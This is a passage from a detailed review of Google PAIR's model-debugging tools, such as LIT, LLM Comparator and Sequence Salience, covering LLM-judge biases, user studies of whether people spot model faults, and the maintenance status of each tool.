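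This case established only that the summary was wrong. Articles similar to one about a cricket captain will naturally contain the word "captain", and the researchers didn't compare the counts with those from other sports articles. PAIR's tutorial offers a different explanation. The article quoted another former captain, and the model seemed to confuse him with Morgan. A user could test this in LIT by deleting the quotation and generating a new summary. Testing the training-data explanation would require retraining the model without the suspicious examples. Tenney and colleagues report neither test, and the case involves only one summary.

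### Internals on display

LIT combines black-box and white-box methods. Slices, edited sentences and LIME require only the model's inputs and outputs, while gradients, attention weights and embeddings come from inside the model. LIT also includes a module for concept activation vectors, which measure how sensitive a model is to a concept that the user defines with examples. LIT doesn't identify the computation that produced a prediction, so the user has to infer it from the displays.

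In an example from the LIT paper, two sentiment classifiers disagreed about a sentence, and one was wrong, but their gradient maps highlighted the same tokens. The maps couldn't explain the error because the classifiers differed in how they used those tokens.

Salience methods can also contradict each other. In PAIR's guide to salience maps, a user suspects a sentiment classifier of sexism because of a negative review of a film with a female lead. Gradient norm and integrated gradients both give significant weight to "actress" and "her", and integrated gradients shows them supporting the negative prediction. LIME gives them small weights in the opposite direction. When the user changes the words to "actor" and "his", the prediction and its confidence stay almost the same. This shows that the gender of these words has little effect on this prediction, but it doesn't rule out sexism in the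 classifier's other predictions.

PAIR therefore recommends comparing several methods and using the maps to form hypotheses to test with slices and edits. This is sensible, but agreement between methods doesn't prove them right. Gradient norm and integrated gradients agreed about "actress" and "her", and relying on them would have led a user to the wrong conclusion about this review.

### Limits and growth

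When Tenney and colleagues published their paper, LIT could handle about 10,000 examples at once. According to LIT's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it needs predictions for the whole data set when the page loads, which can take a while with a large model. Tenney and colleagues also say that LIT isn't directly useful for monitoring a model during training. It works on a finished model or a copy saved partway through training, so a user would have to load several copies to see when a fault first appeared.

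Version 0.4 of LIT, which PAIR announced in November 2021, extended the tool beyond text with preliminary support for tables and images, according to PAIR's *Releases*. It also took over several of the What-If Tool's functions, including partial dependence plots and separate thresholds for different groups. LIT's documentation defines equal opportunity as Hardt and colleagues do, which avoids the confusion in the What-If Tool paper.

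In December 2022, with version 0.5, PAIR renamed the Language Interpretability Tool (LIT) the Learning Interpretability Tool to reflect the wider range of data it supported, and kept the abbreviation. The same version raised the limit to about 100,000 examples and added a display based on Facets Dive. PAIR's documentation now describes LIT as a possible replacement for the What-If Tool on tabular data, but the project's home page still calls LIT's support for tables preliminary and refers users to the What-If Tool. Later versions added salience maps for prompts to large language models.

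Independent evidence of LIT's usefulness is scarce, and there seem to be no published studies from outside Google that report using it to find faults in a model. PAIR asked users on its *lit-annoucements* mailing list to take part in a study of the tool in July 2022. The developers' cases are less conclusive than the What-If Tool's best ones, in which users traced strange predictions to bugs in the code. Wexler and Tenney suggested that the coreference result could guide efforts to reduce the model's bias, but they didn't report trying this.

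## Later tools for large language models, and which tools are still maintained

Much of LIT works best when each example is short and has one correct answer. If someone asks a chat model for a polite email turning down an invitation, hundreds of different replies would do, so a developer has no set of correct answers from which to calculate accuracy or draw a confusion matrix. LIT can measure how closely a summary matches one written by a person, but that kind of comparison helps little when a good reply may share few words with the human-written one. Prompts have also grown longer, and one may contain instructions, worked examples and whole documents. A salience map that shades thousands of tokens separately is very hard to read.

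PAIR published two tools for inspecting large language models (LLMs) in 2024. LLM Comparator shows how two models' answers differ across hundreds or thousands of prompts. Sequence Salience shows which parts of a long prompt influenced an answer.

### LLM Comparator and the automatic judge

Developers at Google often need to know whether a newly tuned model is better than the one it would replace. Human raters can compare the two models' answers, but they cost too much to use on every version. *LLM Comparator* (Kahng, Tenney and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual alternative, using another LLM as the judge. This gave developers a single number, such as a win rate of 54%. To find out why a model had won, developers typically loaded the results into a spreadsheet and read long answers in its cells.

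The developer chooses the new model (A), a baseline (B) and a set of prompts, often labeled by category, such as "coding". Both models answer every prompt. The judge reads the prompt and the two answers, writes an explanation and gives a rating on a seven-point scale. The software turns the ratings into numbers, from 1.5 for "A is much better" through 0.5 for "A is slightly better" to −1.5 for "B is much better".

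LLM judges can favour an answer because it comes first or second, and they may rate the same pair differently on another run. In the paper's main example, the judge therefore rates each pair six times, three of them with the order reversed, and the software averages the ratings. Answer A wins if the average is above 0.25, answer B wins if it is below −0.25, and anything in between is a tie.

Reversing the order removes only some kinds of bias. In this invented example, the two answers are equally good but A's is longer:

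| What the judge favours | Ratings with A first | Ratings with B first | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first answer | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 0 | Tie |
| The longer answer | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | A wins |

More ratings would not help in the second case, because the judge makes the same mistake every time.

### When, why and how a model wins

A table fills more than half of LLM Comparator's screen. Each row shows a prompt, the two answers side by side, the score and a short summary of the judge's reasons. Charts beside the table summarize all the rows, and clicking on a chart filters the table.

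One chart gives the average score and win rate for each category of prompt, with 95% confidence intervals. The intervals matter because some categories may contain few prompts. If model A wins 54% of 1,000 prompts and there are no ties, the interval runs from about 51% to 57%. With the same win rate on 40 prompts, it runs from about 39% to 69%, so A may well be the worse model in that category. The tool highlights statistically significant results. If two models were equally good in ten independent categories, there would still be about a 40% chance of at least one highlight, unless the developer corrected for the number of comparisons.

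Another panel shows why a model wins, according to the judge. Thousands of written explanations are too many to read, so the software groups them:

1. An LLM condenses the explanations for each prompt into bullet points. If four ratings favour A and two favour B, it summarizes only the four.
2. An LLM reads a sample of 200 bullet points and proposes three to five labels, such as "is more concise".
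3. The software computes an embedding for each label and each bullet point. Embeddings reflect wording as well as meaning, so "provides more creative text" and "provides more detailed text" could end up close together. To reduce this problem, an LLM writes three paraphrases of each bullet point, and the software averages their embeddings.
4. A bullet point u joins a label v if their cosine similarity, (u · v) / (|u| |v|), exceeds a threshold such as 0.8. It can join several labels or none.
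5. The software drops labels that cover nearly the same bullet points as another, then repeats the process on the bullet points left over until it has ten labels.

For example, the embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) would match because their cosine similarity is 0.96, but (3, 4) and (1, 0) would not because theirs is 0.6. The panel then shows how often each reason favoured A and how often it favoured B.

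Kahng and colleagues tested the grouping on ten pairs of chatbots. As a reference, they used a separate model that decides whether one statement implies another. This model agreed with human labels on 91% of 800 cases. They compared the tool's assignments with the reference using Jaccard similarity, the number of assignments in both divided by the number in either. LLM Comparator scored 0.63, compared with 0.43 and 0.19 for two standard clustering methods. The reference model matched only 43% of the bullet points to any of the ten labels, so the panel leaves out more than half of the judge's reasons. The standard methods covered a similar share.

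The user can see how the answers differ by looking for phrases that one model uses much more than the other, or by writing a small rule that counts words or detects bulleted lists. PAIR's code page, *LLM Comparator*, gives an example with two versions of Google's Gemma. The judge preferred version 1.1 in most categories, and its reasons were mostly about the amount of detail. The counts showed that version 1.1 used bulleted lists more often and never began an answer with "Sure", whereas version 1.0 often did.

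### How the judge's errors spread

Kahng and colleagues acknowledge that LLM judges are less accurate than human raters. A mistaken rating changes the score, the category's win rate and the counts of reasons, so these displays can be consistent with one another and all be wrong. The confidence intervals cover only the random variation from using a limited number of prompts, so they don't account for a bias that affects every prompt.

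The paper illustrates the danger with a scenario based on real use, though the details are changed. An engineer trains a chatbot on more recent data, and it does well on questions about the news. The judge's stated reason is often "provides more up-to-date information", while many of the older model's answers only apologize for not having current information. The engineer becomes suspicious because the new model so rarely apologizes, and asks a colleague to check whether it is making things up. A judge that can't look up the news might produce the same favorable reason for an invented answer as for a correct one.

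The reasons a judge writes along with its rating also may not describe what determined the rating. For example, a judge might favour long answers but explain each choice as a preference for detail.

Phrase and word counts are safer because the software takes them directly from the answers. They don't measure which answer is better, but they can show that the supposedly more detailed answers are also twice as long. Users can also load human ratings to see whether people agree with the judge. Kahng and colleagues had tried letting users test ideas by asking an LLM questions about every answer, but dropped the feature because it was slow and inconsistently accurate.

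### Use inside Google

In a shorter first paper on the tool, Kahng, Wexler and colleagues (2024) counted more than 400 users at Google after three months. After five months, more than 1,000 users had analysed over 2,500 comparisons. Many teams' evaluation software automatically offered a link to the tool at the end of each run, which must have helped. Just over 280 users had analysed at least three comparisons and just over 100 had analysed ten or more, so roughly 70% had analysed only one or two.

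For the user study, Kahng and colleagues watched six Google employees use the tool in sessions of about 45 minutes, which included an interview and a short tutorial. Each employee analysed a comparison they had recently run at work. One hid the scores and tried to predict them, an easy way to check a judge. Another, who stressed the need to check the judge's ratings, noticed that the new model answered a coding prompt with code alone while the baseline added explanations. This participant filtered for coding prompts and found more examples, and the label "Provide clear explanations" appeared more often in the baseline's favour. A change the participant had made to the model might have caused the difference.

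One participant found the clearest fault after starting with a category that had an unusually high win rate. Prompted by a label about conciseness, the participant counted words and found several irrelevant answers of only one or two words. The paper doesn't report which model wrote them or whether the judge had rewarded them for being concise.

Kahng and colleagues also surveyed 26 people who had used the tool several times, a group unlikely to include people who had given up on it. Eighteen said they often read individual answers, and 22 were satisfied with how easy this was, but only 12 were satisfied with the features for finding patterns. Of the 24 who answered the relevant questions, 20 found the tool helpful for telling two models apart with confidence and for finding ways to improve a model. Kahng and colleagues didn't compare the tool with spreadsheets or measure whether users' conclusions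 were right or led to better models.

### Sequence Salience

LLM Comparator can show that a model tends to give bad answers of a certain kind, but not which part of the prompt is responsible. Tenney, Mullins and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience*, added a display for this purpose to LIT. The user selects a word, sentence or longer part of an answer, and the program uses gradients to score every token that came before it, including earlier parts of the answer. It then adds up the token scores within each word, sentence, line or paragraph:

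score of a segment = Σ s_i

where s_i is the score of token i and the sum covers all tokens in the segment. Darker shading marks higher totals.

Suppose a library's chatbot answers an English question in Spanish. Its prompt has three sentences, and the numbers are invented:

| Sentence in the prompt | Tokens | Token scores | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply in English. | 4 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
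| The library opens at nine on weekdays and at ten on Saturdays. | 13 | 0.04 each | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| Example: Abrimos a las nueve. | 7 | 0.20 each | 1.40 | 0.20 |

The Spanish example stands out, so the developer could translate it into English and run the prompt again. But the sentence giving the opening hours also scores higher than the instruction to reply in English, only because it has more tokens. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that summing token scores can make long segments look too important, though they saw no serious problem in their own examples. Users can check by switching to a view of separate tokens.

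The user can also replace the model's answer with the one they wanted. The map then shows which parts of the prompt would support that answer, and this may suggest what to strengthen. The method needs gradients, so people who can use a model only through a chat window can't use it. PAIR supplied code for Gemma, Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-2, which people can download and run themselves.

Tenney and colleagues illustrate the tool with three cases, all using small Gemma models. In the first, a user of a restaurant app who likes cheese but can't eat eggs asks about quiche Lorraine. The model's output mentions the eggs but still describes the dish as "worth trying". When the developer selects this recommendation, the map highlights a line from one of the worked examples in the prompt, about onion soup containing onions, which the person in the example dislikes. The next line recommends the soup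 anyway, probably because of a copying error.

The map highlighted a correct line near the mistake, and the developer found the error by reading on. The developer then corrected the example and ran the model again, but the paper doesn't give the new answer. With only three worked examples in the prompt, careful reading would probably have been enough to find the error. The method should save more time with a prompt of several pages.

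The developer then adds a principle that the model should say clearly whether a dish suits someone's dietary restrictions. The new recommendation is "Not suitable for you", and the map gives equal weight to the principle and to the model's own analysis of the dish. This suggests that the principle worked. Deleting it and running the prompt again would test this more directly.

The last case shows that a map can look sensible even when the model's answer is wrong. The model picks the right numbers from a mathematics problem but miscalculates. The map spreads its shading evenly over earlier answers in the prompt, so the developer guesses that special calculation notes are distracting the model and removes them. The shading then concentrates on the right numbers, but the answer is still wrong, and the developer concludes that the model is bad at arithmetic.

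Tenney and colleagues warn that most salience methods don't predict what will happen when a user changes the input. Their paper has no user study, and they present its cases as illustrations.

### Which tools PAIR still maintains

PAIR publishes its code on GitHub, where an owner can archive a project. An archived project is read-only, but anyone can still copy and run its code.

| Tool | Latest known release or change | Status in 2026 |
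|---|---|---|
| Embedding Projector | Its parent project, TensorBoard, changed in mid-2025 | Still available in TensorBoard |
| Facets | Last code change, May 2023 | Archived |
| Know Your Data | Last code change, October 2022 | Archived |
| What-If Tool | Last release, October 2021 | Not archived |
| LIT, including Sequence Salience | Last release, December 2024 | Not archived |
| LLM Comparator | Last listed update before archiving, February 2025 | Archived in February 2026 |

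The last change to Facets came on 24 May 2023, and PAIR had archived it by October 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, a site that collects data on open-source projects. PAIR archived LLM Comparator on 12 February 2026, less than two years after releasing it to the public. Neither tool will get fixes from PAIR unless the team reopens it.

The What-If Tool is nearly as inactive, although PAIR has not archived it. Its last release, version 1.8.1, came out on 12 October 2021, and its main code changed only six times between January 2022 and February 2025, according to RepositoryStats. In November 2026, 1.8.1 was still the newest version of PAIR's *witwidget*, the package that runs the tool in Python notebooks.

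It is less clear whether LIT is still maintained. It remains open to changes, but there is little sign of new development. PAIR's project list showed an update on 20 February 2026, but three other projects had the same date, which suggests routine housekeeping. An earlier copy of the list gave a recent update date even for a project labelled "Deprecated". Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / PAIR-code/lit committers* lists no code contributors to LIT in the preceding year, though it is unclear which year that covers. PAIR's *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)* describes the tool as "under active development by a small team", but LLM Comparator's page has the same words below a notice that the project is archived.

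The December 2024 release of Google's *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)* requires a version of the numerical library NumPy older than 2.0, so someone whose other software needs a newer version has to install LIT separately. Problems like this tend to accumulate when a project stops releasing updates.

The archiving of these tools doesn't show that they were useless. Facets is still the most popular project on PAIR's list, bookmarked by more than 7,000 users, and some of the older tools' functions survive in LIT. Ecosyste.ms' *lit-nlp* page recorded 6,641 downloads of LIT in a single month in late 2026, though an unknown share of such downloads come from automated systems. PAIR has not publicly explained why it archived LLM Comparator. The public version contained only the core features of the one used inside Google, and its archiving doesn't show whether Google's teams stopped using the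 internal version.

In June 2026, Google's *LLM Comparator* page still explained how to use the public version, which PAIR had archived four months earlier. Researchers continue to cite the work, for example in *Token Signatures of Code* (2026), which compares how different models write programs. Others have built similar software. *CLEAR*, by Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, presents an open-source package that uses an LLM judge to find the reasons behind a model's errors, because a score alone shows which model is better but not why.

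### What PAIR builds now

PAIR's most active public project is Deliberate Lab, a platform for live experiments with groups of people and AI agents. In their 2025 paper *Deliberate Lab*, Qian and Tsai explain that few existing platforms supported live group studies at scale, and that most studies needed custom software. An LLM can take part in a discussion or mediate it, and the researcher can step in while the experiment is running. In a 12-month public trial, 88 researchers used the platform in experiments with 9,195 participants, according to the paper's abstract.

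PAIR's *Deliberate Lab* had 3,457 listed code changes in late March 2026 and 3,620 two months later, an increase of 163. By comparison, the What-If Tool had six changes in about three years.

PAIR's other recent projects include Lumi, which uses AI to help people read research papers, and AutoNotes, an experimental note-taking program that lets users chat with their notes. PAIR has also published Model Alignment, a library that turns a user's feedback on a model's answers into a better prompt. Deliberate Lab, Lumi and AutoNotes help people work with AI models or study how others do so. A developer looking for the cause of a wrong prediction would still have to use older tools such as Facets and LIT, or software from outside PAIR.

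## Studies of whether people find faults with such tools

Most accounts of people using PAIR's tools to find faults in models come from the tools' developers, who chose which cases to report. A controlled study gives stronger evidence. Researchers show one group the predictions of a model with a known fault, along with a tool's explanations, and show another group only the predictions. They then count how many people in each group find the fault. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes this design, which Ribeiro and colleagues used in 2016 to test LIME. They also asked people to choose between two models that scored about equally well but only one of which had a fault.

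No study of this kind seems to have tested the What-If Tool. The nearest is in *FairSight* (2019), which presents a competing program for checking whether a ranking of people is fair. FairSight's makers recruited 20 people, most of them graduate students who knew machine learning, and had each person use both programs in random order. Participants worked with German credit records and tried to protect women from discrimination. On the nine questions that both programs could answer, they were right 95% of the time with FairSight and 80% with the What-If Tool, a difference of just over one question per person.

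An answer counted as correct if the participant pointed to the relevant information on the screen, such as a fairness score of 0.85, and nobody had to find a hidden fault. FairSight's makers based the questions on the stages of their own framework, which probably favoured their tool. The result suggests that people with some training can usually read what the What-If Tool displays, but we have to look at studies of other tools to learn whether they would notice something wrong.

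### Faults in the census data

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues used the same census records that PAIR uses to demonstrate the What-If Tool. They first asked six data scientists at a large technology company about common problems in their work, then built those problems into the data or the questions. They gave each of eleven data scientists the data, a trained model and one of two charting tools.

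Six of them used a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each input feature:

score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(weekly hours) + …

Only the curves enter the score, so charts of them show the whole model. The other five used SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which divides the credit for a complex model's prediction among the input features. In principle, SHAP adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change each one causes in the prediction.

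This averaging can hide the importance of a feature that appears twice. Suppose a model gives someone a 30% chance of a high income before it knows anything about their education. Learning either the name of their degree or their level of education as a number raises this to 50%, and learning the other then adds nothing. Each feature adds 20 points in one order and zero in the other, so SHAP gives each of them 10 points. Education then looks half as important as it is. Kaur and colleagues included this fault among their six:

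| Problem | How it appeared in the experiment | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values filled in badly | The age of 10% of high earners changed to 38, the average | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Three names for federal employees | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Education included both as a name and as a number | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly hours grouped into 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 of 11 |
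| Outdated data | A question about using a model trained on 1994 data today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few examples to debug from | A request for improvements based on 20 misclassified people | 8 of 11 |

Participants got credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion, or for wanting more tests, and the questions about the first four problems named the affected columns. Even so, participants found those four problems only 11 times out of a possible 44. The high score for outdated data means less, because asking whether a 1994 model would work today almost reveals the answer.

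The charts clearly showed the altered ages as a spike in predicted income at 38. One participant saw the spike and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Another compared averages in the data, found that they matched the SHAP chart and was fully satisfied. But the averages and the chart came from the same altered records, so their agreement was no evidence that the ages were right.

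The What-If Tool could have made this fault harder to see. Its partial dependence plot tests ten equally spaced values by default. Ages in the census file run from 17 to 90, so the plot would test roughly 33 and 41 but skip 38. Unlike the charts in the experiment, the tool would let a user type 37, 38 and 39 into a record and watch the score jump, but the user would first need a reason to try those ages.

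Most of the 11 participants missed faults that were clearly visible in their charts, or explained them away. All of them had charts, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done better or worse without charts.

### Over-trust

Kaur and colleagues attribute much of this to over-trust, or relying on a tool more than it deserves. Participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at an average of 5.6 on a scale of 1 to 7. Some trusted SHAP because it was public and popular, and one said it "must be doing something right". Two others had the opposite problem and made little use of their tool because its explanations were less clear than they had expected.

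To test over-trust on a larger scale, Kaur and colleagues surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. Each person saw charts from either the GAM or SHAP. For about half of them, the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least influential features appeared most important.

These nonsensical charts made people less confident that the model was reasonable. But the people who saw them rated the explanations as reasonable about as often as those who saw the real charts, were no more likely to voice suspicions, and considered the model just as ready for use. About two-thirds of all respondents rated the model favourably for deployment.

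Some of those ratings had little to do with the charts. One respondent wanted to deploy the model because its performance figures looked good, and both models classified about 90% of the test records correctly. Other respondents used the charts to come up with a story that explained the model's output. One who saw rearranged SHAP charts explained why a married, college-educated person would earn a high income, and thought the result made sense.

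Few respondents understood the charts. Depending on the chart, 1.9% to 5.6% could accurately say what the score axis measured, and about half showed no understanding of it. People with more machine-learning experience read the charts better and were less willing to deploy the model, but the relationship was weak. Kaur and colleagues describe the correlation between experience and confidence in the explanations as strong, yet at −0.17 it accounts for only 3% of the variation. A respondent with two months' experience worried about the spike in the late thirties, while one with four years' experience saw no "red flags" in rearranged charts.

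Respondents who used the GAM read its charts more accurately than those who used SHAP, felt more confident that they understood them and found the work less demanding. When the charts were nonsensical, GAM users also had less confidence in the model. These results don't establish that GAMs help people find more faults, because the counts from the first experiment combine both tools and the two tools explained different models.

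*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) reports that people who better understood charts explaining biased models tended to trust those charts less. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) proposes using conversation to correct people who read more into an explanation than it supports.

### Salience maps and defective image models

PAIR's Language Interpretability Tool relies heavily on salience maps. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such maps help people reject a bad model. In the study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs, with the model's prediction and a salience map for each, and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend the model for sale.

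The maps came from three methods: plain gradients, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over several noisy copies of a picture. These are the median ratings for a sound model and two of the faulty ones:

| Model | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

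Participants firmly rejected the model trained with wrong labels, mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. They did the same with a model whose top layer had lost its trained weights and with one that had not been trained on the breeds in the pictures. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people rely mainly on predictions, even when they have maps.

The model that relied on the background is an exception, because the maps evidently helped participants see that something was wrong. Most participants who judged it said the map had not highlighted the part of the picture they expected, and with two of the three methods they rated it well below the sound model. But some participants still recommended it, and with integrated gradients its median rating was no lower than the sound model's.

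Computer tests in the same paper help explain why results differed between faults. Adebayo and colleagues trained a classifier on birds pasted onto sky and dogs pasted onto bamboo forest. It could tell the backgrounds apart 97% of the time without an animal present, and the maps correctly highlighted the background. The maps were nearly useless for detecting wrong labels. The researchers compared maps of the same picture from two models, one trained with the picture's correct label and the other with a wrong one. Similarity scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, where 1 means identical.

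Every participant saw a map, so we can't tell how people would have rated the models from predictions alone. Adebayo and colleagues also point out that people may rely less on predictions when they know less about the subject than they do about dogs. LIT offers similar gradient methods for text, but its users can also delete a suspicious word and run the model again, while the study's participants could only look at the results they were shown.

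*AnomalyExplainer Explainable AI for LLM-based anomaly detection using BERTViz and Captum* (2025) describes a system that combines a chatbot with BERTViz, which draws a model's attention weights, and Captum, which calculates attributions. Seven of about ten participants in its study either didn't use the visual tools or found them unhelpful, though they liked the chatbot and its written explanations. Timeouts and stray code in the output were part of the reason. The study asked what people liked, which is a poor guide to whether they would catch a wrong prediction, since a fluent explanation can also be wrong.

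### Fairness toolkits at work

Laboratory tasks leave out much of what makes a tool hard to use in a company. In 2021, Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh studied these difficulties with fairness toolkits, which are software packages for measuring and reducing differences in how a model treats groups of people. They compared six toolkits, including the What-If Tool, and conducted a focus group, interviews and a survey.

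*The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits* reports that toolkits took a long time to learn and gave little guidance on which measure of fairness to choose. Some overwhelmed users with information, while others oversimplified complex results. Practitioners also had trouble fitting the toolkits into their existing software and explaining the results to colleagues without technical training.

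The lack of guidance is a serious problem for a tool like What-If because its five fairness strategies can lead to very different decisions about the same loan applicants. A user who picks an unsuitable measure may conclude that a model is fair when it isn't. Thirunahari quotes a warning that a badly designed toolkit could "engender false confidence in flawed algorithms". Kaur and colleagues observed the same risk with charts.

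Lee and Singh asked practitioners what they needed but did not count the faults those practitioners found. Developers in open-source projects mostly use fairness toolkits to diagnose unfairness, and few adopt the toolkits' methods for reducing it. Developers tend to add the diagnostic checks early and seldom change them afterwards.

### Structured testing with CheckList

People found more faults when they had a list of things to test. Ribeiro, one of LIME's creators, and his colleagues presented such a list for language models, called CheckList, in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020). It names abilities a model should have, such as handling negation, synonyms or the order of events, and suggests three kinds of test. A minimum functionality test uses simple examples with known answers. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the prediction, such as replacing one person's name with another.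 A directional test makes a change that should change the prediction in a particular direction.

CheckList also provides templates, such as "I am a {protected group} {noun}", that a user can fill in to generate hundreds of sentences. Like the What-If Tool, CheckList is a black-box method, but its users write tests, while users of PAIR's tools mostly explore displays.

Eighteen people with some experience of language models had two hours to test a BERT model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Six worked unaided, six received the list of abilities, and six received both the list and the templates. They wrote only minimum functionality tests. The averages were:

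| | Unaided | List | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Abilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The list accounts for most of the improvement and took almost no effort to provide. People who had it found two and a half times as many bugs as those who worked unaided. Adding templates produced far more examples but few extra bugs, and with six people in each group, the small difference in bugs could easily be due to chance.

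Participants rated the severity of the bugs they found, which might have inflated the counts, but a new person who rated the bugs separately gave nearly identical totals. The experiment is stronger evidence than the study by Kaur and colleagues because it included an unaided group. However, it compared CheckList with no help, and no participant used a visual tool.

CheckList was also useful to experts. In a session of about five hours, the Microsoft team responsible for a commercial sentiment classifier thought of roughly 30 tests and ran about 20 with the researchers' help. The team found many bugs it hadn't known about, even though it already had its own tests for problems such as negation.

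In one of PAIR's case studies, LIT's developers found that a BERT classifier correctly classified all 56 film-review sentences containing "not". Ribeiro and his colleagues also tested a BERT classifier trained on film reviews. It was right on 91.5% of the reviews with some form of negation, but it failed simple negation tests that they had written themselves. The sentences in a data set may not include the cases that are hard for a model.

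The other result is that a model linked "he" to male-dominated occupations more readily than "she". LIT's developers showed this but didn't report whether the model linked "she" more readily to female-dominated ones. Ribeiro and his colleagues tested both kinds of occupation with a different model, which answers questions about a text. Given examples like "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who is a doctor, the model wrongly chose the man 89.1% of the time. When the man was the doctor, it wrongly chose the woman only 3.2% of the time. For secretaries, the corresponding error rates were 4.0% and 60.5%. The model had probably learned stereotypes about the occupations, because a general preference for men wouldn't explain the errors about secretaries.

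### Automated search for weak slices

A list of possible faults helps people find only the faults on it. Wexler and colleagues reported that some What-If Tool users wanted the software to automatically find groups of examples on which a model does badly. Slice discovery algorithms do this by grouping examples that have similar embeddings and many errors. A person then tries to describe what the examples in each group have in common.

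In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) checked whether those descriptions were right. They trained a model to detect objects in photographs from COCO, the collection that Google's researchers had explored with Know Your Data. Two algorithms, DOMINO and PlaneSpot, then selected photographs in which the model often missed an object, such as a giraffe or a pair of skis. For comparison, the researchers took random samples of the model's errors.

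Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 sets of 20 photographs and wrote down where they thought the model did badly, for example "broccoli on pizza". The researchers then collected other photographs that fitted each description and calculated

gap = accuracy on all photographs of the object − accuracy on photographs that fit the description

A description counted as correct if the gap was more than 20 percentage points. The researchers found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions:

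| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| DOMINO | 73% |

Only DOMINO's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. The random condition resembles opening one cell of a confusion matrix in Facets Dive and looking at the pictures. About two-thirds of the ideas people formed in that condition were wrong by the study's standard, although an idea about a group on which the model is 15 points less accurate also counts as wrong by that standard.

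Students' descriptions were no more likely to be correct when they fitted most of the photographs. Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% for the two algorithms overall. For example, a model might miss 20% of all giraffes, including 100 of the 500 standing near fences. An algorithm that looks for similar errors could select 20 of those 100 photographs. The user would then see 20 missed giraffes near fences and might conclude that the model does worse there, even though it misses the same share of giraffes elsewhere.

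The three students who looked at each set also disagreed about what they saw. For the two algorithms, all three gave the same description in only 25% of cases, and in 30% each gave a different one.

Newer systems have made the search more convenient, but their user studies don't all address this problem. *HiBug2* (2025) describes a program that finds weak slices and labels them with visible attributes. Its user study measured the preferences of just four people, who all favored it over the previous version on every criterion, including how useful the slices seemed. *Divisi* (2025) presents an interactive tool for finding subgroups. Its study protocol asks people to explore airline satisfaction data, then discuss whether they need to find new subgroups in their own work. Such interviews can improve a design, but they can't show how many of the subgroups point to real faults.

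### What fixed tasks may miss

Supporters of visual exploration can reply that these studies expect too much of charts, which are meant to suggest ideas that people then test. PAIR gives similar advice about saliency maps, and in the What-If Tool's best case studies, people searched the code or training data after seeing a strange plot.

Johnson and colleagues' experiment partly supports this reply. Their students saw a fixed grid of photographs and couldn't look for others, though several wanted to. One wrote that retrieving more images would have helped to "see how good my label" was. A tool that lets users search the whole data set could let them check this. The researchers also suggest showing people examples that contradict their idea, because most tools retrieve examples similar to those that inspired it.

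Experiments in which people work alone on fixed tasks also can't measure how colleagues help each other find faults. A doctor looking at a chart with an engineer, for example, might recognize an impossible value that the engineer would accept. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies. They found that making sense of a model was often a group effort, in which people with different jobs compared their expectations of how it would behave. Practitioners also used explanations to build trust within their organizations.

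The reply is reasonable, but it depends on people carrying out the later test, and many respondents to Kaur and colleagues' survey were ready to deploy the model without one. Group discussion could also spread a mistake, since some respondents said they would use the charts to persuade a customer that the model was ready.

How often a user can acceptably be wrong depends on how much effort a wrong idea wastes. If checking an idea means editing a record or filtering a table, a user can be wrong two times out of three without wasting much time, and PAIR's tools make many such checks quick. A wrong idea wastes much more effort in an example from Johnson and colleagues, in which a carmaker wrongly concludes that its model misses stop signs in snow and sends vehicles to collect more pictures.

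Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently over a longer period. PAIR's trials of the What-If Tool lasted two to three weeks but had no comparison group. A fairer test would give one group a visual tool and another its usual scripts for several weeks, then count the faults each group confirmed and measure the time it spent on false leads. Auditing games, in which one team hides a flaw in a model for others to find, come closer to such a test because the investigators can choose their own methods.

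## How mechanistic interpretability differs

Mechanistic interpretability looks for the computations inside a model that produce its behaviour, whereas PAIR's best-known tools work mostly from inputs and outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for calling research mechanistic. The research has to examine something internal, such as activations, attention heads or weights, and it has to support a causal claim, normally by changing the internal part and checking the effect on the output.

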